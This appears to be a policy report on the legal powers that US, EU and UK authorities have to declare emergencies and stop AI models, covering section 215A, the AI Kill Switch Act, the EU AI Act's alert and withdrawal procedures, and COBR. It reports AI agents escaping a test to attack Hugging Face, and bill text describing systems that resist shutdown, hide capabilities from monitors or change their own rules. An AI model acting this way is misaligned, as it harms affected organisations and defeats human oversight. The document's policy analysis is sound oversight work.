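Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015 to protect the electricity grid, gives the power to declare an emergency and the power to issue orders to different people. The President sends the Energy Secretary a written directive or determination identifying a "grid security emergency". The Secretary may then order, without notice or a hearing, whatever emergency measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure.

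The definition covers direct physical attacks on this infrastructure. It also covers geomagnetic storms, and malicious acts using electronic communication or electromagnetic pulses, if they disrupt the devices or networks on which the grid depends. In both cases the event must significantly harm the grid's reliability, but the President can act when the danger is imminent.

If a hostile government sent an AI agent into the control systems of American utilities, the President could identify an emergency without much legal difficulty. The law is less clear if an agent broke in without instructions, because the statute requires a "malicious act" and perhaps no person intended one. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a power company instead, the President's lawyers would have had to decide whether software can commit a malicious act.

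Before giving an order, the Secretary must, as far as the urgency allows, consult other federal agencies, the electricity industry and the authorities in Canada and Mexico. The order can bind the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure, as well as the bodies that oversee the grid's reliability. It lasts at most 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the President states in writing that the emergency continues or that the measures are still needed.

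This arrangement matches each decision to what the officeholder is likely to know. The President has to accept that the grid is in danger, while the Secretary can draw on engineers who know which equipment to disconnect. The short expiry also forces both of them to reconsider. But the Secretary can't use section 215A until the President has acted, however obvious the danger. Section 202(c) of the same law lets the Secretary order changes to electricity generation and supply in an emergency without the President, but Congress designed it mainly for shortages.

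Neither section grants a general power to shut down AI systems. An order under section 215A has to protect the grid, so the Secretary couldn't use it to cut power to a data centre just because an agent there was attacking banks. This limit supports Colgan and colleagues' doubts about cutting an escaped system's power.

### Who may order a developer to act

For now the most useful power belongs to the Commerce Department, whose June order against Anthropic temporarily blocked access to the company's new models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu thinks export controls were the wrong tool, and his office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

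He is right that it was awkward, because export controls only govern which foreigners may receive a technology. An agent that an American company runs in the United States and that harms only Americans might not involve an export.

The Justice Department also has its own AI task force, which it created by a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact for the Super Intelligence Force. On 3 December the department published guidance for prosecutors who review companies' compliance programmes. Officials drew attention to controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super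 Intelligence* (2026). The threat of prosecution may make developers more careful, but it won't stop an agent that is already inside somebody's network. For that, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge to issue an injunction.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July by Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a direct power to order a shutdown. The sponsor's text of 13 July applies to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

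The Secretary could act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident would qualify if a system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down would also qualify, as would a system's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The last kind of covered incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

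The Secretary would act through the director of CISA and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The President has no role in the text. Nobody would have to declare an emergency, because the Secretary's finding that an incident has occurred is enough to allow the order. The same official would therefore judge the danger and choose the remedy, an arrangement that section 215A avoids.

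The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, or shut the system down completely. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order. A Homeland Security Secretary could therefore leave a shutdown in place indefinitely unless a court intervened. By contrast, the Energy Secretary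 has to go back to the President every 15 days to keep a grid order in force.

The definition of loss of control is broad. It includes a system altering its "operational rules" without authorisation, which could describe a coding agent that changes a settings file it was told to leave alone. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown over a change like that, but the Secretary would decide what is proportionate.

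The bill also misses cases it should cover. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face attack and the June order against Anthropic. But a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover such a case. Lieu could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they entered Hugging Face's servers. That seems reasonable, but the requirement that the company offer the system to others would still be an obstacle.

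The Anthropic case doesn't fit either. Lieu's office says Commerce acted because the models were dangerously good at hacking, but a dangerous ability alone isn't a covered incident. If Congress wants Homeland Security to be able to act before an incident, it will have to add that power to the text.

Supporters mostly argue that somebody must be able to stop these systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees the largest developers can shut down their own models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to brakes, which let people drive fast, and expects controllable agents to sell better. Lieu's office cites polling from the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, which is different from giving Homeland Security control over it.

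The objections are often to shutdown mandates or AI legislation in general. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave the kill switch with the companies. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His objection applies less to Lieu's bill, because its cost and revenue thresholds would exempt most medical software. Michael has warned that a law written by "535 legislators" could kill the industry.

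Congress also has a rival bill before it, the Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Commerce could step in before anybody was hurt, but officials would have to defend a prediction. If both bills passed, two departments could stop the same company on different grounds, and Congress would need to say which of them had to act.

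At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. He will have more influence in the next Congress, since House Democrats have elected him to their leadership and will hold the majority. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches might win supermajorities in Congress. The bill may need such majorities, because Trump opposes binding AI regulation and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

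### What regulators and governors can do alone

Regulators of particular industries already have emergency powers that don't depend on the President declaring anything. These are some of the clearest.

| Regulator | What it can order | Limit in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | Ground aircraft immediately, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 | Reaches the aircraft and airlines, not a general-purpose model |
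| Food and Drug Administration | Make a manufacturer stop distributing a medical device that is likely to cause serious harm or death | Reaches an AI diagnostic tool, but probably not the model underneath it |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Order a licensed reactor to shut down at once | Protects the reactor while the agent keeps running elsewhere |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days | Can halt the whole market only if the President doesn't disapprove |

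These agencies can often protect the public without determining what went wrong inside the model. If an AI tool starts giving hospitals dangerous readings, the Food and Drug Administration can act on the readings. But each agency covers only its own industry. If many industries used a faulty model, several agencies could issue separate orders while the developer kept supplying it to everyone else.

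Governors can declare emergencies in their own states and have done so over cyberattacks. Louisiana's governor declared one in July 2019 after ransomware hit several school systems, and the declaration let the state send in the National Guard and its own technical staff. A governor could send similar help to the victims of an AI agent, but stopping the agent would be much harder. A governor's power to commandeer private property might extend to a data centre in the state, but the developer would probably sue and could have copies of the model running elsewhere.

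The new state AI laws don't fill this gap. Tam describes duties beyond incident reporting in *United States*, such as publishing safety plans, undergoing audits and protecting whistleblowers, but no power to stop a model. California would go further if its legislature enacted the shutdown power that the governor's panel recommended in November. Varona (2026) writes in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the recommendations aim to close a federal oversight "gap".

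Congress could also limit what states may do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Frontier Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't mention emergency shutdowns, so California could argue that it could still order one. According to a summary that Trahan published on 19 November, state laws that protect people better than the federal one would instead remain in force, though she had not yet released the matching text.

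## Finding who can declare an emergency in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model, a power that the US Congress is still debating. The EU also has procedures for bringing national governments together in a crisis, but no rule connects them to the Commission's power over AI models. The officials who supervise AI models may warn crisis managers, but in most cases they don't have to. No EU institution can declare a general state of emergency.

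### What reaches the AI Office

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

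A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code but Meta hasn't, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Act's definition of a serious incident almost always requires actual harm, as Gomez and colleagues point out, so a provider may have no duty to report a near miss.

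On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that although the companies were sending reports, the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

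The AI Office has other sources of information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for engineers and contractors, through which officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who wrote in. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's provider. The general complaints tool is less useful here because it doesn't accept complaints about model providers' duties.

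### How the scientific panel raises an alert

The Act also created a panel of independent scientists who can themselves warn the AI Office. The European Commission recruited 60 experts, who took up their posts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. None may work for an AI provider.

Their formal warning is a *qualified alert*. Under Article 90, as reproduced in RGPD's *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel may send one when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Suspicion is a suitably low bar for a warning. The alert must give a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The experts can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves.

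*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of the 60, for an alert. Because the rule counts members and not votes cast, an absent expert has the same effect as one who votes no. The panel's rules of procedure can reduce this effect with a silence procedure, in which a member who doesn't object by a deadline counts as agreeing.

Getting evidence from a company is slower. The expert in charge of a task needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, to ask for a provider's documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse. In a fast-moving incident, the panel may therefore have only public information when it decides whether to issue an alert.

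Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has another two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask the panel for more information, in which case the two weeks start only when the answer arrives. If the office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. Under the regulation, the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents but not when it closes an alert, which is odd because an alert is more serious than a document request.

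Two weeks is quick for a regulator, but it is longer than the three days over which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel doesn't appear to have sent an alert about that attack or any other incident.

### What the Commission can do to a model

An alert gives the Commission a reason to act but doesn't oblige it to. The Commission can also use its powers without one, as it has since August. At some steps, it has to involve the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat.

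| Step | Who takes it | How fast | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Commission, through the AI Office | Each request sets its own deadline | More than 30 requests |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | No time limit in the Act; depends on access | No formal evaluation known |
| Require mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Commission | No minimum or maximum period | None known |
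| Fine the provider (Article 101) | Commission, after hearing the provider | Slow, because the provider can contest the findings | None known |

The AI Office has no legal personality, so the Commission is responsible for whatever the office does. The commissioners can delegate routine decisions to a single commissioner or a senior official, but a decision to withdraw a leading American model would almost certainly reach the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. When the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Whoever has to approve a restriction will therefore consider trade as well as safety.

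The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date is probably more reliable than the 29 August given in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Some requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and others covered copyright, which is unlikely to cause an emergency. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

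*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A crisis manager would want these answers on the first day, but the Commission was asking for them almost four months after the Hugging Face attack.

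Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the AI Office as investigating both companies, as do Fischer and Presta. That may overstate what has happened, since in Lisbon Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open after its requests for information. Uuk reports that in November three civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further and use the whole "escalation ladder", up to removing models from the market.

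Evaluating a model requires access to it. The detailed rules for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A draft would have let the Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, according to CMS. But the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access, but the provider might accept the fine rather than break a US order.

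The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has few people to run them. The AI Office employs around 125 staff, including 38 added in the summer to monitor AI companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks this is far too few.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article doesn't expressly attach that condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore, in principle, demand a withdrawal within hours, though its lawyers would want strong evidence because the provider could challenge the decision in court.

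The article also lets the Commission "request" these measures. A company that ignores a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Commission cannot carry out the measures itself. If a company refused during an emergency, the fine would come long after the damage.

### Whether these powers cover a model in testing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models at that stage. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejects this. He told AFP (carried by The New Indian Express) that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. *Europe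 Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts questioned this in September. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they were still contesting the Act's reach in October.

Both sides can find support in Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. As with the AI Kill Switch Act, much depends on whether an agent that has broken out of its test still counts as being tested.

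Even if Regnier is right, restriction, withdrawal and recall are poorly suited to an unreleased model because they all take a model off the market. The Commission would do better to make the developer isolate its test environment, but that is a mitigation measure, so the AI Office would have to evaluate the model first.

### What national authorities can do

Every member state has market surveillance authorities, which check that products are safe. Article 79 gives them power over AI *systems*, the products that companies build around models, such as a tool that decides which hospital patients to see first. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, the authority can tell the company to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline the authority sets, at most 15 working days away. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system from its national market.

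After imposing a ban, the national authority must tell the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object in most cases. The ban applies in the meantime, so the authority can protect its own population before the Commission has taken a position.

The authority has no power over the model a system is built on. The AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Mondaq, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A French authority could therefore act against a French company's hospital tool, but it would have to turn to the AI Office about ChatGPT.

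Other laws can fill part of this gap. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, which it could do without the AI Act or an emergency. OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks.

### How ministers get involved

These regulators can stop a product, but they can't close a port, call out the army or decide which hospitals get help first. For decisions like these, governments have to talk to each other, usually through the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states meet. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months. Ireland holds it until the end of 2026, and Lithuania takes over in January 2027.

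The presidency decides whether to activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), the EU's main procedure for coordinating governments in a crisis. It first consults the affected member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief. Any member state can ask for activation, but the presidency can refuse. In the lighter mode, officials share information and write joint reports on the situation. In the full mode, the presidency also calls meetings of the affected governments, EU bodies and outside experts to prepare decisions for ministers.

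The arrangements cover any kind of crisis, so an AI incident could qualify without a change in the law. But activation gives the presidency no power over a company or a model. The Croatian presidency activated the lighter mode for COVID-19 on 28 January 2020 and the full mode on 2 March, after Italy had locked down several towns.

The presidency can choose whether to activate the IPCR unless a member state invokes the solidarity clause in the EU treaties, in which case it must. A government can invoke the clause if its country suffers a terrorist attack or a disaster that it can't cope with alone, but none ever has.

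Cyberattacks have a more developed route to ministers. In June 2025 the Council adopted a *cyber blueprint*, a recommendation on who does what in a cyber crisis. National response teams handle the technical work. EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises, operates above them. It assesses the consequences of a large attack and advises political leaders. The presidency can then use the IPCR. Under EU law, an incident is large-scale if it exceeds one country's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two countries.

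This route's advantage over the AI Act is that it can start with a report from the victim. Under the EU's main cybersecurity directive, important organisations such as hospitals and power companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, even if they don't know that an AI agent was responsible.

The cyber route still has two weaknesses for AI incidents. It does little for an incident that isn't a cyberattack, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. It also gives the AI Office no seat of its own. The Commission is a full member of EU-CyCLONe when a large incident threatens essential services and an observer otherwise, but it could send cybersecurity officials who have never read an AI company's incident report.

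The *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act*, which has applied since 29 May 2026, comes closest to providing for a real declaration. The Council can activate an emergency for up to six months at a time, but only if the Commission proposes it. They activate a milder "vigilance" mode in the same way.

Governments wanted this law after COVID-19, when member states closed borders and blocked exports of masks to one another. The law limits such barriers and lets the Commission ask companies to share information about their supplies and prioritise urgent orders. These powers would help if an AI attack had paralysed Europe's ports, but they don't include switching off the AI system responsible.

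Since 2022, the Commission has been able to recognise a public health emergency at EU level after considering expert advice, but it has no equivalent power for AI.

### Why national security stays with the member states

Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments kept this responsibility because armies, police forces and intelligence services answer to national parliaments, and voters would hold their own leaders responsible for failing to protect them. The AI Act does not change these powers, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

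An AI incident could divide responsibility between a member state and the EU. If a hostile state used a model to attack Polish railways, Poland's intelligence services might know who was behind it, while the AI Office might know how the model worked. Neither could order the other to share what it knew. Poland could declare an emergency under its constitution, but only the Commission could enforce the AI Act against the model's provider.

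An emergency across the EU would therefore be a collection of national emergencies. Each government would decide whether to declare one, and the rules differ between countries. In France, for example, the cabinet can declare a state of emergency, but only parliament can extend it beyond 12 days.

### Following one alert to the ministers

Suppose that in January 2027 several members of the scientific panel suspect that a widely used model is helping criminals break into hospital systems in three countries. The hospitals have noticed the break-ins but not that they share a cause. The table shows the steps between the panel's warning and the ministers.

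| Point in the route | Must the warning go further? |
|---|---|
| Panel members discuss their suspicion | Optional: the panel "may" send an alert, and 31 members must agree |
| The AI Office receives the alert | Optional: it must decide within two weeks of a complete alert, but it can close it |
| The AI Office decides to use its powers | Required: it must inform the AI Board first |
| Board members hear about the alert | Optional: no rule in the Act makes them tell their ministers or their crisis authorities |
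| The Commission considers telling EU-CyCLONe | Optional under the AI Act |
| A government learns of the danger | Optional: it may ask the presidency to activate the IPCR |
| The presidency receives the request | Optional: it may activate, in either mode, or decline |
| Ministers discuss the crisis | Optional: the Commission may propose an internal market emergency, and the Council may activate it |

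The one compulsory step applies only after the AI Office has decided to act. If the office closes the alert, the regulation doesn't require it to tell the Board that the panel sent one. So thirty-one scientists could warn of a danger to European hospitals without any government hearing about it. The experts would find it hard to bypass the office, because they have signed a promise not to disclose confidential information from their work.

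The required step is also weaker than it looks, because Board members tend to be digital policy officials who may not have contact details for a crisis manager. In November, a warning to the Board would still have reached the government that could activate the IPCR, because Ireland happened to chair the Board while holding the Council presidency. Uuk reports that the Board has since adopted new rules, under which it will elect a chair for two years. The rules apply from its next meeting, expected in early March. An elected chair will give the Board more continuity, but this link to the presidency will probably disappear.

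The hospitals' reports might reach ministers first. If three countries reported break-ins within 24 hours, EU-CyCLONe could notice the pattern and alert the presidency without help from the AI Office. Ministers would then know that hospitals were under attack but not that one model connected the cases. The people who suspected that connection would still be waiting for the AI Office to assess their alert.

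The EU could fix much of this by requiring the AI Office to copy every alert to the Board and the presidency on the day it arrives, including alerts it later closes. However, 27 governments would then hear an unproven suspicion about a named company, and one might leak it. That risk seems tolerable because an alert already needs a majority of the panel, and the presidency could start with the IPCR's lighter mode, which would do little harm if the panel turned out to be wrong.

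Even after ministers received the warning, they couldn't order the provider to withdraw the model, because the AI Act doesn't give the Council that power. If they wanted it off the market, they would have to ask the Commission.

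## Finding who can declare an emergency in the United Kingdom and Australia

British and Australian ministers make their most important decisions together, in cabinet. They argue in private, then all defend the agreed position in public, even if they opposed it. In an emergency, one department leads the response, but its minister still needs other ministers to use their own powers. Both governments decided long ago who leads on floods and epidemics, but neither seems to have publicly named a department to lead on AI incidents.

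### How COBR works

Most British statutes give powers to "the Secretary of State", the minister who heads a department, and few give any to the Prime Minister. In a serious crisis, several ministers may therefore each hold some of the powers the government needs. They meet in COBR, the government's crisis meeting, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Officials, police chiefs and scientists join them as needed. Once those present agree what to do, each minister gives the orders that their own department can lawfully give. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so convening it activates the government's crisis response but does not legally declare an emergency.

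The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, describes the procedure in its crisis manual, the Amber Book, revised in 2025. Cabinet Office officials usually call a COBR meeting after talking to Downing Street and the department most affected. The Prime Minister tends to chair in very grave crises, and otherwise the lead department's Secretary of State usually does. The choice of chair can become a political issue. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the COBR meetings on COVID-19 in January and February 2020, and critics later attacked Boris Johnson for not chairing one until 2 March.

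Under the *lead department* rule, the government decides in advance which department will plan for each type of emergency and run the response. The health department leads on pandemics, for example, and the environment department on floods. If it's unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office must decide. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the rule doesn't work for emergencies that hit every department at once. The government kept the rule for most risks but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in emergencies of that kind.

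### Which department would lead on AI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its website places it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which suggests that this department would lead. But the department isn't listed among the bodies behind the Cabinet Office's 12 October announcement on preparing for AI incidents, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The Cabinet Office also answered the press on AISI's behalf in September. The Cabinet Office may have taken over AI policy, or it may just be coordinating.

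In a recent cyber attack, the victim made the first important decision and didn't need emergency powers to do so. On Thursday 26 November, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, noticed unusual activity on its systems. The department took its online services down as a precaution and began investigating with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, according to LBC's *DWP cyber incident ‘probably an attack’, former UK technology chief says*. Burnham later said that officials had followed a "well-rehearsed plan", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The department also put 600 extra staff on its helplines.

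On the Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack using AI tools. Later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" it. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that other government statements that day did not confirm it. Burnham didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself.

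By then, cyber officials had been running the response for four days. Many AI incidents will probably also start as ordinary service failures. If the government named a lead department for AI incidents, it would also need a rule for when that department takes over from whoever is already in charge.

Burnham has become much more involved himself. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a Financial Times report that he had promised to take personal charge of defending Britain against AI risks. He will chair a new AI Cabinet Committee, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Ministers can make binding decisions in a committee like this without going to the full Cabinet, so it could settle which department leads. Downing Street describes the committee's job as gaining the benefits of AI while managing it safely, which sounds more like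 policy than crisis management. The October announcement also mentions a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Unless somebody writes down how these two bodies relate to COBR, officials could spend the first hours of an incident working out which meeting to call.

### Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make *emergency regulations*, temporary laws that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Under the older law, the monarch first proclaimed a state of emergency. There is now no separate declaration, but whoever makes the regulations must begin them with a statement that describes the emergency and confirms that they meet the Act's conditions.

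The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in some part of the UK. War or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security also qualifies. Damage to human welfare includes death, injury, homelessness and damage to property. It also includes disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

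An AI agent that disabled hospitals across a region would meet this definition. Nobody would have to show that a person intended the harm, so British lawyers wouldn't have to argue about whether software can commit a malicious act, as American lawyers might under section 215A. The DWP attack probably wasn't serious enough, because payments continued. But the department makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day, and if an attack had stopped them for a week, ministers could have argued that it disrupted the supply of money.

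The emergency must also have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need must be urgent. Ministers can't use them if existing law would work well enough and quickly enough.

The King normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, which means he formally approves a text prepared by ministers. If arranging this would cause serious delay, a senior minister (the Prime Minister, any Secretary of State or a commissioner of the Treasury) can make them alone. The Act defines serious delay as one that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent or limit such damage.

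The transport secretary could legally make emergency regulations about an AI incident without asking the Prime Minister, but would probably lose their job soon afterwards. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, might not be able to make them, because although he attends Cabinet, he could use the fallback only if he were also a Secretary of State. In a fast-moving incident, the minister who understood it best might have to find a colleague to sign the regulations.

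Parliament checks the decision afterwards. A minister must put the regulations before it as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Both Houses can also amend or cancel them. If Parliament is away, it must return within five days. Approved regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones and seek approval again. Regulations can't ban strikes, introduce conscription, change the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

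No government has used Part 2 since Parliament passed it. One reason is the test of existing law, because ministers can usually find an ordinary statute that will do. Another is that the government may have time to pass a new law. In March 2020 it had enough warning of COVID-19 to pass the Coronavirus Act in under a week, and it imposed the lockdown in England under a 1984 public health law. Ministers said that Part 2 was for emergencies that left no time to legislate. Critics suspected that they also preferred the weaker scrutiny under the 1984 law, which gave Parliament 28 sitting days to approve urgent regulations.

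An AI incident might suit Part 2 better than the pandemic did, since an agent can spread through networks faster than Parliament can debate a bill. If an agent were attacking hospitals from a British data centre and the owner refused to disconnect it, emergency regulations could force the owner to do so. If the agent were running on servers in Oregon, ministers could order British network operators to block it, but they would need American help to stop it.

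The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could make emergency regulations less necessary. It would bring data centres into the cyber security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As introduced in 2025, it would also let ministers direct regulated organisations when national security is at risk, without declaring an emergency. In October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill to cover loss of control of AI systems. The bill does not currently cover government services such as the DWP's, and an amendment would commit the government only to reviewing whether to include them.

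### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI has neither COBR's convening role nor a minister's legal powers. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in February 2025 that its staff are "not politicians – nor should they be" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). That month, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described AISI's job as building up scientific evidence to help policymakers keep the country safe. The same announcement calls the NCSC the national technical authority for cyber security, including the security of AI, while AISI has no comparable title.

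AISI can't compel a developer to give it access to a model. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. By 12 October AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government. Negotiated access may be enough for testing before a release, but it is much riskier during an incident, because AISI would have to ask for the logs and the company could take a week to reply.

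In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, criticised this arrangement and argued that AISI should belong to a regulatory system with legal powers to demand access and keep unsafe products off the market. A legal power would help most with a company that had something to hide, but it might damage the relationships that give AISI early access to models. A US export-control order could still block access, as the EU found with Mythos.

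In October the government said that AISI and the NCSC were examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments usually prepare for. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses. The pairing is sensible because it combines AISI's knowledge of the models with the NCSC's knowledge of how to run an incident response. But the work was still in progress, and the announcement didn't say which body would tell ministers that an incident had become an emergency.

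### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to Burnham. Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, at his request, and he read parts of it to MPs. The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, they also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

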